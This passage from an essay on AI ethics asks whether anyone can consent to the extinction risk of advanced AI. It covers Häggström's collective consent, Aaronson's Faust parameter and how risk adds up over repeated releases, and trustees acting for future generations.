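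Yet Häggström does not think everyone should have to agree. If each person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead, and the technological progress that has made us so much richer would stop. But without one, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it, and it would be wrong to call that informed consent. Here he draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that consent means little without a right to opt out.

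Häggström proposes collective consent instead. It would require democratic elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters were well informed about them. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition had been met.

This is a sensible standard for a government, but a majority can't give up the objections of the people it outvoted. Its vote can make the decision legitimate, just as an election makes a government legitimate even for its opponents, but it is much less clear whether that is enough when the losing side could die. Voters in one country would also be accepting the risk for everybody else.

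Nor could one vote settle the matter for good. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new system separately, because the risks add up. If each release had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be:

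0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Voters would need to approve the total risk or vote again before each release. Voting again has the advantage of including new voters. A child born in 2026 could vote on a launch in 2044, even if she owes her existence to what voters decided about an earlier launch.

Häggström deliberately leaves distant generations out of the argument. He has some sympathy with the view that they matter enormously, but considers it an impractical detour when AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. Consulting people alive today would reach nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe that soon, but a much smaller share of those who would live under a permanent loss of control.

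Suppose we tried to include future people in a referendum on Build or Wait, and each of them would vote for the option that leads to their own existence.

| Future people included | Votes for Build | Votes for Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Those who will exist if society builds | 10 billion | 0 |
| Those who will exist if society waits | 0 | 10 billion |
| Both groups | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Both groups, if Build leads to 100 billion people at level 10 | 100 billion | 10 billion |

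In the first two rows, voters unanimously approve whatever society was already going to do. Including both groups leads to a tie, although one group would live far better than the other. In the last row, Build wins easily because it creates more voters, and a company that promised a trillion digital minds would win by even more. Some people might vote against their own existence on principle, as the woman in 2250 might if she cared enough about self-government, but we could only guess how many would, and guesses can't replace their actual votes.

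### Can a trustee consent for them?

We could appoint someone to look after future people's interests instead of imagining how they would vote. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and can review what they do but cannot overrule them. Lawrence suggests that the International Court of Justice could accept written arguments from organisations acting for future generations. Lawrence and Reder (2025) argue that the court's own legitimacy is at stake, because later generations also need to see it as legitimate.

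The law already lets some people make decisions for those who don't yet exist. In England, a judge can approve a change to a family trust on behalf of unborn grandchildren if the change benefits them. The judge does not need to know which grandchildren will be born, because it is enough that they will have more money, whoever they are.

A trustee for the people of 2250 could reason the same way and reject Build, because whoever is alive then would be at level 40 instead of 70. This is a judgement about how well a generation will live, so calling it consent would be misleading. When parents agree to an operation for their daughter, she exists before and after it and can later tell them they were wrong. If the trustee approves Build, the people at level 40 can complain that they had a bad trustee, but they would not have existed under a better one.

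*Turpin* contains the closest legal parallel. The court said that parents who know about a hereditary disease can consider whether being born is in the child's own interest. A trustee with that power could refuse to create people at level −20. The power would not help the trustee choose between a group at 40 and a group at 70, because both would have lives worth living and neither would gain if the other were created instead.

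The risk of extinction is an even harder problem for a trustee. Suppose that launching a superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise leads to lives at level 90, while waiting leads to lives at level 70. A trustee who cares only about how well future people live, whoever they are, should approve the launch, because future people will live at level 90 if it succeeds and there will be no future people to let down if it fails. To give the risk any weight, the trustee must also have a duty to make sure that future people exist. That duty can't be owed to those people themselves, so it has to come from the impersonal value of their lives or from what living people want for the future.

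A trustee could avoid some of these difficulties by trying to keep the decision open. If the parliament of 2026 bans superintelligence, a later parliament can lift the ban, and people born in the meantime will have a vote on it. They will not have that vote if an earlier generation has already launched a system that nobody can switch off. This is an advantage of waiting, but it does not help a patient who will die before the next vote, and whose own vote counts now.
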